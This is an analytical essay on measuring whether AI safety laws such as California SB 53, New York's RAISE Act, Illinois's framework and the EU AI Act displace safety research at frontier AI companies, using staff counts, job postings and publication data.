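Much of the work now required by law began voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. An analyst who compares 2022 with 2026 would therefore credit the law with work that these companies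 had started years before.

Some of the voluntary work may have been a response to expected regulation. A company that expects a law has reason to adopt a framework early, both to be ready and to influence what legislators write. The available dates are not enough to distinguish this motive from a sincere wish for safer models.

In 2024 California developers also had to consider SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. The legislature passed it in August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to write a new policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A company that prepared for SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 would already have had some compliance staff in a year that a study of SB 53 might treat as "before" the law.

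Anticipation, meaning a change in behaviour before a duty takes effect, can reverse the apparent result. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and would have kept 100 without the law. After the law is signed but before it takes effect, the company moves six of them to compliance work. Once the law is in effect, the company hires technical writers and returns two of the six to research. A study that starts on the effective date would show a gain of two researchers, which suggests that the law increased research, while one that starts at signing would show a loss of four.

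Levi and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires one, so some audit work may appear in 2027 or earlier. Companies may also prepare for audits elsewhere, such as in New York, where a bill on third-party verification went to a Senate committee in May 2026 (FastDemocracy, *S 10373*, 2026).

The laws' dates also fall close together. The EU duties began to apply 58 days before Newsom signed SB 53. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. A change in hiring that month could be a response to any of these. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's both take effect on 1 January 2027, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

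### Four windows to measure

Instead of choosing one date, an analyst can measure the change over four windows:

- From proposal to signature, companies lobby and prepare for what the law might become. This window ran from January to September 2025 for SB 53. It is hard to interpret because bills change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes an earlier version with annual outside audits from 2030, which the final law dropped.
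- From signature to effect, companies know their duties and can hire people and draft documents. They had 94 days under SB 53 and have about nine months under the amended RAISE Act. For the Illinois framework they have almost 18 months, which leaves more time to hire new people instead of reassigning researchers.
- From effect to enforcement, companies have to do the work but regulators cannot yet punish them. In the EU this window lasted from August 2025 to August 2026. California has no such gap, because its attorney general could seek penalties from the first day.
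- After enforcement begins, companies also respond to regulators' questions and the risk of fines. For the EU this window had lasted only four months by early December 2026.

All four need a baseline from before the proposal. The quietest period in California was the three months between the SB 1047 veto and the introduction of SB 53, but that is too short to show a trend, and the AI Act had been law since August 2024. A reasonable compromise is to use 2023 and 2024 as alternative baselines. If the law appears to displace research against one and increase it against the other, a comparison group is needed to tell which it did.

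Monthly data should also mark each developer's model releases, because transparency reports are due at release. Otherwise, a busy month before a launch can be mistaken for an effect of the law.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies also don't know whether the state laws will last. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration's executive order of 11 December 2025 then directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

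An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but a federal law could override one (pre-emption) and a court could strike one down. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The three states let developers meet some of their duties by following designated federal rules, but Illinois accepts only federal rules that require independent audits. Davis Polk noted in its analysis of the final RAISE Act that no federal standard for incident reporting existed yet.

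Other states legislated despite the threat. According to Capitol News Illinois, Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

Doubt about whether a law will survive should weaken its measured effect, especially on decisions that are expensive to reverse. Suppose a company would hire ten permanent compliance staff if the law were certain to survive, but thinks it has only a 60% chance. If the company scales its hiring to those odds, it hires six, and a study of hiring would find only 60% of the effect that a secure law would have had. The same doubt could lead a company to postpone a research programme that it would otherwise have started to meet its duties.

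But the company must still file the required reports. If they take ten FTEs of work and it has hired only six people, it may temporarily reassign four researchers. Compliance work then rises by ten FTEs and research falls by four, a displacement ratio of 0.4. If the company had expected the law to last, it would have hired all ten people, and the ratio would have been 0. Uncertainty about whether a law will last can therefore make it appear to cause less hiring and more displacement than it otherwise would.

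The state laws are similar, which limits this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, and a company that lost its duties in one state would still have most of them in the others. Federal pre-emption could remove all three laws at once, but it would not affect the EU's rules, so a company that sells its models in Europe has a reason to keep much of its compliance staff whatever the federal government does.

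### Dates, triggers and new tasks

The last column of the table below lists the duties each date adds for a company that already meets the earlier ones. The companies named under SB 53 are those likely to be covered, since California has no official list.

| Date | Law | Trigger | Bound companies | New tasks for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; safety duties if training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Providers of new models, including Meta and other companies that did not sign the Code | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; for systemic risk, also model tests, risk assessment, incident reports and security |
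| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; probably Meta and xAI | Public framework with yearly review, transparency reports, quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, state incident reports and a whistleblower channel |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, enforcement | Same as in August 2025 | Same as in August 2025 | Answers to the Commission's requests and investigations |
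| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Large developers operating in New York; official list to follow | Incident reports within 72 hours, and a disclosure statement every two years |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois, first duties | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Large developers operating in Illinois; official list to follow | Yearly disclosure statement, separate filings to Illinois, and machine-readable risk summaries |
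| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act, older models | Model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Providers that still offer such models | The EU duties, extended to those models |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois, remaining duties | Large developer, with 90 days' grace on the audit for newly qualifying companies | Same as in January 2027, plus companies that have since qualified | Illinois framework, annual independent audit and publication of the audit report |

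## Counting safety staff and job openings

To find out whether a law has reduced safety research, one can start by counting people. Staff are a stock, counted on a given date, while job openings are a flow, counted over a period, so openings can rise while staff numbers fall. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers in January. During the year it advertises 20 research posts and fills 15 of them, ten researchers leave, and eight move to compliance work. The company has 97 safety researchers in December, but someone who looked only at its job openings would have concluded that the team was growing.

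### What companies disclose about their teams

The simplest way to count safety staff is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, does this in the survey for its twice-yearly scorecard of AI developers. It asks companies to name each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research, describe the team's mission and estimate its number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. Five of the nine companies graded in the institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number.

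The question had appeared a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), when three of seven companies responded.

| Company | Answer in summer 2025 | Answer in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Four teams "and more", no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question appears |
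| Meta | Did not return the survey | Two teams, no number |
| xAI | Three FTEs on research and model improvements, one on product safety | Did not return the survey |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in 2025) | Confidential | "10+" FTEs on product safety |

Z.ai's number is weak evidence about research. The company put all of these people in a team for "immediate product safety", which works on problems such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The survey distinguishes this work from fundamental research, and much of it would not meet the five criteria for research. The team also may not have grown between the two surveys, since the company may instead have become more willing to disclose its size.

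xAI became less forthcoming. When it didn't return the 2026 survey, the Institute wrote that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. A missing answer isn't a zero, but the four FTEs that xAI reported in 2025 also suggest a very small team.

Anthropic's answer is the most frustrating for a study of SB 53. In late 2025, Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute (2025) the same list of teams, word for word, as in 2026, although the California law took effect between the two surveys. Anthropic could have doubled or halved the size of its safety teams in that time and still given the same answer.

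A staff total from OpenAI would also have been hard to use, because it would combine research, compliance work and mixed work. The eight groups on OpenAI's list include mechanistic interpretability, which is research by most definitions, but also preparedness and dangerous-capability evaluations, whose staff likely do much of the testing that the laws now require.

Anyone using the 2026 table should also check it against the companies' original responses. In the row just above the staffing question, the same explanation about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so at least one answer seems to be in the wrong column.

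Participation has risen since summer 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, reported that five of the eight graded companies took part in the winter 2025 survey. The number was the same in 2026. Even full participation would not be enough to measure displacement, because the question covers only technical staff. The answers leave out the lawyers and technical writers who prepare required reports, so nobody could calculate how much compliance work a company had added. A more useful question would ask for the number of full-time-equivalent staff in research, compliance work and mixed work on two dates, such as 1 January 2025 and 1 January 2026, using the same definitions for both.

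### What outsiders have counted

Companies rarely say how many safety staff they employ, so outsiders have made their own estimates. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. These figures come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

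Olson called the estimate rough, and Mentat points out that it doesn't define a safety role. Alignment researchers, red-teamers who attack models to find weaknesses, trust-and-safety staff and policy staff do different jobs. If half of the 373 people moderate content or write policy, the number of safety researchers is below 200.

A count from the previous year shows how much definitions matter. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the organisations working on technical AI safety and estimates the number of FTEs at each. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) arrives at about 600 technical FTEs worldwide, up from an estimate of 300 in 2022, and another 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. Its figures for the big developers are small:

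| Company | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 analysis | Safety staff, Olson's 2026 count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Together about 170 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Together about 170 |

The analysis also lists ten governance staff at OpenAI. Including them brings the company's total to 25, still an eighth of Olson's figure. OpenAI's safety team is unlikely to have grown thirteenfold in so short a time. But anyone who used the 2025 figure as the level before SB 53 and the 2026 figure as the level after it would calculate thirteenfold growth, and might credit the law with a huge increase in research.

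Readers of the 2025 analysis objected to its company figures. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and another thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. The author explained that the estimates were intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and that they covered only teams working full-time on safety. The figures could therefore leave out many employees who sometimes do safety work.

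Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 version estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new version estimated more than 100. The reader argued that if each update finds people the last one missed, the current total may be 50–100% too low. The author replied that the new version included more organisations and used a different assumption about how they grow.

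The 2025 analysis gives every organisation its current size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010 as well as in 2025. This makes the series unsuitable for studying a law, because a company that cut its team from 60 to 30 after the law passed would appear to have had 30 all along. The analysis also reports that technical safety staff grow by 21% a year, but that rate can't be used to estimate how a company's team would have grown without the law. Under this assumption, all the growth comes from new organisations rather than from existing teams taking on more people.

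### Making a better count

To improve on these estimates, an analyst should list safety staff by name as of a fixed date, record why each person is included, and repeat the count with the same rules. The list should classify people by their work, because safety teams include people who do work other than research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI, led transparency work on its safety team. His post would be included in a count of the team but might not be in a count of researchers.

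Any list from public sources will miss people, but ecologists have a method for estimating how many. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An analyst can use two lists of names in the same way. If n₁ people at a company describe themselves as safety researchers in online profiles, n₂ appear as authors on its safety papers, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

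N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 60 people in the profiles, 40 authors and 24 people on both lists, N is 100, although the lists contain only 76 different names. The formula assumes that people on one list are no more likely than their colleagues to be on the other, but researchers who publish a lot probably also keep fuller profiles. That makes m too large and N too small, so the result is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

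A constant undercount does less harm than a changing one. If an analyst misses 40% of a team every year, the measured growth rate is still correct. If the analyst misses 40% in the first year and 20% in the second because a new data source became available, a team that stayed at 100 people appears to grow from 60 to 80.

The analyst also needs to record why people leave. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Three departures would shrink a team of 200 by 1.5% and a team the size that xAI reported in 2025 by 75%. In neither case would they be evidence that paperwork had displaced research.

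### Changes in how researchers spend their time

Even a perfect list of safety staff could miss the main effect of a law. If 30 safety researchers keep their titles but start spending a third of each week on required filings, the company loses ten FTEs of research and gains ten of compliance work, which is full crowding out. The Future of Life Institute's instructions to count each person once, by primary team, would still give 30 both before and after.

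An increase in research is equally hard to see in headcounts. Suppose the same 30 researchers had been spending a fifth of their time on a voluntary safety framework. When a law makes the framework compulsory, the company hires six technical writers to take over the work. Headcounts show six more compliance staff and no more researchers, although time spent on research has grown by the equivalent of six full-time staff.

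A time-use survey measures these changes directly. Each participant divides the previous week's hours among research, compliance work, mixed work and everything else, using the same coding rule as the rest of the study. The organisers should assign people random weeks across a full release cycle, since required testing peaks before a launch. Someone outside the company should collect the answers anonymously, because managers who lobby against a law would like to see high compliance hours. Researchers who dislike paperwork may also overestimate how much of it they did.

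Such a survey can detect a shift of a third of the week, but not a small one. Suppose 50 people answer, and the share of their time spent on research typically varies by 20 percentage points from person to person. The average then has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. If a different 50 people answer a year later, the margin of error on the change is nearly 8 points. Asking the same people both times usually reduces that margin, because much of the variation comes from lasting differences between their jobs.

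It is too late to take a baseline from before SB 53, unless a company can reconstruct one from old calendars and project records. In Illinois, the yearly audits don't start until 2028, so a company could survey its safety staff during 2027 to learn how they divide their time before auditors arrive, though some staff would already be preparing for the audits.

Outsiders have to infer how safety researchers spend their time from indirect evidence, such as the lists of contributors on some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. An analyst can check how many of the people who wrote a company's safety papers in a given year, such as 2024, contributed to each system card before and after a law took effect. If 5 of 40 contributed to a typical card in 2024 and 15 of 40 in 2026, researchers are probably doing more of the testing and writing that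 accompany a launch.

The comparison should be per card, since a company that releases twice as many models will name more contributors over a year. The credits also don't show how long each person worked. A contributor may have spent an afternoon checking a paragraph or three months designing a new test, and the second would be mixed work. The measure can't be used for companies that don't list names.

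Staff profiles on professional networking sites can show when someone moved from an interpretability team to one that handles regulatory assessments. They are much less useful for detecting gradual changes within a job. Many people update their profiles only when they look for work, so the dates may be months late, and a generic title such as "member of technical staff" reveals little about what someone works on. Evidence of a shift is stronger when it appears in both profiles and system cards.

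### What job openings show

Openings are easier to find than headcounts because companies publish them, and they reflect hiring decisions sooner. A manager who decides in March to hire three compliance specialists may advertise the posts in April. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for the research group Epoch AI. In early March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

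The low research shares don't by themselves show that other work, including compliance, is displacing research, because they are shares of all openings, including those in a rapidly growing sales department. Denain and Hutcheson don't give the research shares for a year earlier, but their sales figures make it possible to calculate how much those shares would have fallen if sales had grown while the mix of all other openings stayed the same.

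In March 2026, sales made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings and research made up 12%, so research was 17.4% of the openings outside sales. A year earlier, sales made up only 17% of openings. If research was also 17.4% of the rest then, it was 14.4% of all openings. Growth in sales openings alone could therefore have lowered the research share from 14.4% to 12%. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a fall from about 8% to 7%. Only a larger fall would need another explanation, and even then the number of research openings might have grown.

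The problem also affects shares of staff, such as Olson's 3.4%. Mentat notes a report, published days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If the workforce doubled and the safety staff grew from 200 to 300, the safety share would fall by a quarter while the team grew by half. The same can happen across a whole field. A commenter on the 2025 field analysis estimated that the number of AI capabilities researchers grows by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. At growth rates of 35% and 21%, safety researchers who start as 10% of the combined total would make up 7.4% after three years, even though their number would have grown by 77%.

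Denain and Hutcheson's research category also covers much more than safety. A company could replace every safety opening with one for research on making models more capable, and the 12% would not change.

They also warn that one listing for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. The numbers are small. OpenAI's 21 openings for its chip project made up 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 listings in total and about 50 in research. Five more or fewer research listings would change research's share by 0.7 percentage points.

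Counting the openings visible on one day creates a further bias, because jobs that are hard to fill stay online longer. If a company advertises ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month, and the research jobs take six months to fill while the sales jobs take one, a visitor will typically see 60 research openings and 10 sales openings. If the company began filling research jobs faster, the number of visible research openings would fall even though it advertised just as many. Analysts can avoid this bias by counting each job only in the month it first appears.

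### What the 80,000 Hours job board shows

Safety jobs are easier to find on the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and selects jobs it thinks could help reduce major risks. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Staff tag each posting with the main skills required, and many have two or three tags.

| Skill | Share of all 3,654 postings | Share of 645 postings at AI companies |
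|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% |

The second column of figures covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic accounted for 253 of the 645 postings. Across the whole board, 14% of postings needed management skills and 1.2% needed legal skills.

These tags identify skills rather than kinds of work. There is no compliance tag, so a job preparing reports for California could appear under policy, legal, operations or "other". Of the 44 postings with a legal tag, 25 also had a research tag. More than a quarter of all research postings also had a policy tag, and many of those jobs probably involve studying laws rather than models. Information security is just as ambiguous, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased models. A new security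 job might be compliance work, research or an ordinary response to hackers.

The tags have also changed. Jobs that needed strategy skills fell under operations until mid-2024, when strategy got its own tag. A chart of operations jobs would probably show a drop then, even if employers wanted the same people as before.

Changes in the board's coverage can create false trends too. 80,000 Hours reports in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. It says it had become better at finding jobs, which may explain part of the rise. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, which 80,000 Hours notes coincided with its decision to rank AI governance among its top careers. After that decision, the board's staff may have looked harder for such jobs.

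Over roughly the year to early 2025, the board listed fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied yet, and both companies faced much the same prospect of regulation. The difference therefore probably had other causes, such as changes in strategy or in how each company advertised jobs. Similar swings after a law takes effect are weak evidence that the law caused them.

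### A procedure for tracking openings

For a study of displacement, an analyst would do better to collect the postings from the companies themselves:

1. On the same day each month, save the full text of every opening on each company's careers page, including companies that the laws don't cover. Copies in public web archives can fill in some earlier months, which helps with a baseline for 2023 and 2024.
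2. Remove duplicates. Companies often list one job separately for several cities or repost it after a few weeks, so matching job numbers and near-identical descriptions should count once. Keep permanent invitations to apply in a separate category, because they don't correspond to a particular vacancy.
3. Classify each description as research, compliance or mixed work, with the same rule and the same checks between coders as for staff.
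4. For each company, report the number of new research openings, the number of new compliance openings, and the first number divided by the second.

Step 3 requires reading whole job descriptions because titles can suggest safety work where there is none or hide it where it exists. Denain and Hutcheson found an OpenAI opening for a "Research Engineer" to run models on a consumer device, with no obvious connection to safety. Anthropic had three openings for legal staff to negotiate data-centre contracts, which a search for legal titles would wrongly count as compliance with safety laws. A search for "AI safety" would miss many relevant jobs because companies also use terms like red teaming, preparedness, evaluation infrastructure and AI assurance for such work.

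Job descriptions can also mislead, because employers write them to attract applicants. An advertisement may dwell on original research and mention the quarterly risk summary in a single line. If a description lists both kinds of work, coders should mark the job as uncertain so that the analyst can test the count with the job in either class.

Hiring more salespeople doesn't change the ratio in step 4, so the ratio avoids the denominator problem. But it can't show displacement without the counts. The next table starts with an imaginary company that advertises 400 jobs a year, including 60 in safety research and 6 in compliance, and then changes one thing at a time.

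| What changes | All openings | Research | Compliance | Research share | Research openings per compliance opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 60 | 6 | 15.0% | 10 |
| The company adds 200 sales jobs | 600 | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 10 |
| The company adds nine compliance jobs | 409 | 60 | 15 | 14.7% | 4 |
| Nine compliance jobs replace nine research jobs | 400 | 51 | 15 | 12.8% | 3.4 |

The research share falls most when the company adds sales jobs, even though research hiring is unchanged. Sales jobs rightly don't affect the ratio, but it drops from 10 to 4 when the company hires compliance staff in addition to researchers, which isn't displacement either. Only the number of research openings clearly distinguishes the last two rows. The analyst still has to compare that number with how many research jobs the company would have advertised without the law, because research openings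 can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as AI systems taking over some of the work.

The ratio also varies by chance. A company that advertises an average of six compliance jobs a year will often advertise four or eight, and with 60 research openings the ratio would then be 15 or 7.5. Monthly ratios would vary even more, and the ratio is undefined in a month without compliance openings. It is better to collect the data monthly but calculate the ratio over a year, or to pool several companies that face the same duties.

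## Counting safety publications

Papers show some of what a company's researchers have finished, while job openings show what the company plans to do. Papers are also dated and stay online, so an analyst can still reconstruct a company's output from before the laws. But companies choose which results to release, and a paper may appear a year or more after the work.

### Building a publication series

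An analyst counting safety papers by year has to decide where to search, which papers concern safety, which organisation each belongs to, and how to divide credit when several organisations contributed.

The big machine-learning conferences are the easiest place to look because they publish complete lists of accepted papers. Those lists leave out workshop papers, blog posts and preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review), which make up a large part of safety work. Another approach is to follow citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude pick out and summarise the ones on safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, but which papers it includes depends on the starting list. It also missed two papers from Transformer Circuits,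 the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. Missing a company's papers matters more in a study of regulated companies than in a survey of the whole field.

The total can differ several-fold depending on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of *Mind the Gap!* on papers that both studies covered. Of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had labeled safety, Silva and Oduro's narrower definition put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Either definition can show a trend if it stays the same from year to year, but people's standards drift. A compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an early list of safety papers, called some of its entries very borderline and said they would probably not be included today. Language models make it easy to avoid this problem by reclassifying every year's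 papers with the same instructions.

Linking papers to organisations is hard because many preprints don't list affiliations in a form that software can read. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers 33,061 AI preprints from 2024 but leaves the affiliations of 9,720 (29%) unresolved. It classifies 1,902 as entirely from industry. If a tenth of the unresolved papers were also entirely from industry, that count would be about 50% higher.

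Many papers have authors from several organisations. With fractional counting, a company that employs two of a paper's four authors gets half a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Compared with counting whole papers, it reduced the companies' total from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. If company researchers stop leading projects and only advise outside teams, fractional counting could reveal the change because their share of the authors shrinks, while whole counts would miss it because their names still appear on as many papers.

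### Growth that began before the laws

The most useful source for dating the growth in safety publications is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities based on its title and abstract. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

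| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Legal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 | None |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 | None |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 | EU AI Act becomes law in August |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 | EU duties begin in August; Newsom signs SB 53 in September |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 | SB 53 takes effect in January |

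The 2026 row covers only two of the three conferences because NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year. Its number of papers can't be compared with the 2025 number, but the share of papers about safety can, because that share is similar at all three conferences.

The share doubled between 2024 and 2026, but it had already almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, before either the EU duties or SB 53 applied to anyone. If it had risen by as many percentage points in 2026 as in 2025, it would have reached 8.0%; if it had grown by the same proportion, 8.9%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the series gives no sign that the laws sped up or slowed the growth.

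Most of the 2026 papers were also written too early to show an effect of SB 53. ICLR closed its submissions in September 2025, days before Newsom signed the law. ICML's deadline came in late January 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, so researchers must have started most of those projects before it did. Some companies may have anticipated regulation, but expecting SB 53 in 2025 could not have caused the jump in 2024.

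Silva and Oduro found almost the same pattern at ten conferences, with a safety share of 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies probably share some mistakes. Both cover the same three conferences, have nearly identical categories, and used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The conference series also contains little work by the companies that the laws cover. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searches the safety papers' full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirms a link in about 600 of some 2,300 papers. These groups backed 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 whose text was available in 2026. The number of papers they backed grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because most of the growth came from researchers elsewhere.

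Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, fewer than MATS (48), a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, and Mila (46), a research institute in Montreal. The classifier was biased towards non-corporate organisations, which partly explains this ranking. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

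Even with the more generous count, the three companies appear on at most 232 papers, a tenth of the total. If a law halved their output, the total would fall by about 5%. The number of safety papers doubled in 2025, and at that rate other researchers would make up the loss in about a month. A study of displacement therefore needs to track each company's output separately over time.

### What the companies publish

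*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) builds such series from the companies' websites. The series cover 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to classify each item as safety or non-safety by its title, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic.

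All of these items predate SB 53's effective date, so a researcher whose study begins in 2025 could easily blame the law for a decline that Anthropic's blog already showed. But the decline may not be real. A reader of Finke's cross-post pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place many of its safety posts appear. Finke agreed that a new version should include it.

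Such an omission can reverse the apparent trend. For example, a company might put 10 safety posts and 10 other posts on its main blog in one year. Two years later, it might put 8 safety posts and 12 others there, plus 12 more safety posts on a new site. The safety share would fall from 50% to 40% on the main blog but rise to 62.5% across both sites.

Another commenter objected, more seriously, that the companies publish very little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months, but the commenter replied that such work rarely appears at all. The commenter also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. If this is right, the share mostly reflects what each company is willing to publish. A laboratory that releases 20 safety papers and 60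 capabilities papers has a safety share of 25%. If it starts withholding 40 of the capabilities papers, the share doubles to 50% without any additional safety research.

Strauss and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using a research database, OpenAlex, along with the OpenAI and Anthropic websites. Their data cover 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 are about safety and reliability. After adjusting for authorship, they put the safety share at 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities. Research on alignment and testing was already accelerating at the companies well before California or the EU required them to do any testing.

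Total output also appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Secrecy and Google DeepMind's new role in building products are possible reasons, but output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have the same commercial motives. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* shows that academic AI preprints rose by 54% in the same year, so part of the decline may come from gaps in the database.

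*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides a baseline from before the laws. It found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The count includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
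| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Five smaller subjects, including honesty and unlearning | 11 |
| Safety in systems of several AIs | 0 |
| Controlling AIs that may be misaligned | 0 |

Among the smaller subjects, power-seeking and honesty have three papers each, unlearning and safety by design have two each, and models deliberately built to be misaligned have one.

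These 80 papers amount to about 31 a year across three companies. If papers appear independently at that rate, the yearly count would usually fall between 20 and 42 by chance alone. Two years would have to differ by about 15 papers, half the annual output, before an analyst could be confident that the underlying rate had changed. Pooling several years makes smaller changes detectable, but the analyst has to wait longer for the data.

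A few people can account for much of a company's output. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reported on a preprint by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues about 317 private AI companies that had each reached a valuation above $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more papers as first or corresponding author. If two of those eight resigned soon after a law took effect, the resulting drop in papers could be mistaken for displacement by the law.

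### Secrecy, legal caution and delay

Companies became more secretive before the safety laws applied. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that leading AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret after the release of ChatGPT, and in some cases to stop publishing. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the company imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

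A new embargo causes a temporary drop in publications that is easy to mistake for a drop in research. A laboratory that finishes five papers a month normally publishes 60 a year. If it introduces a six-month embargo in January and keeps finishing papers at the same rate, it publishes nothing until July and only 30 papers that year, then returns to 60 the next.

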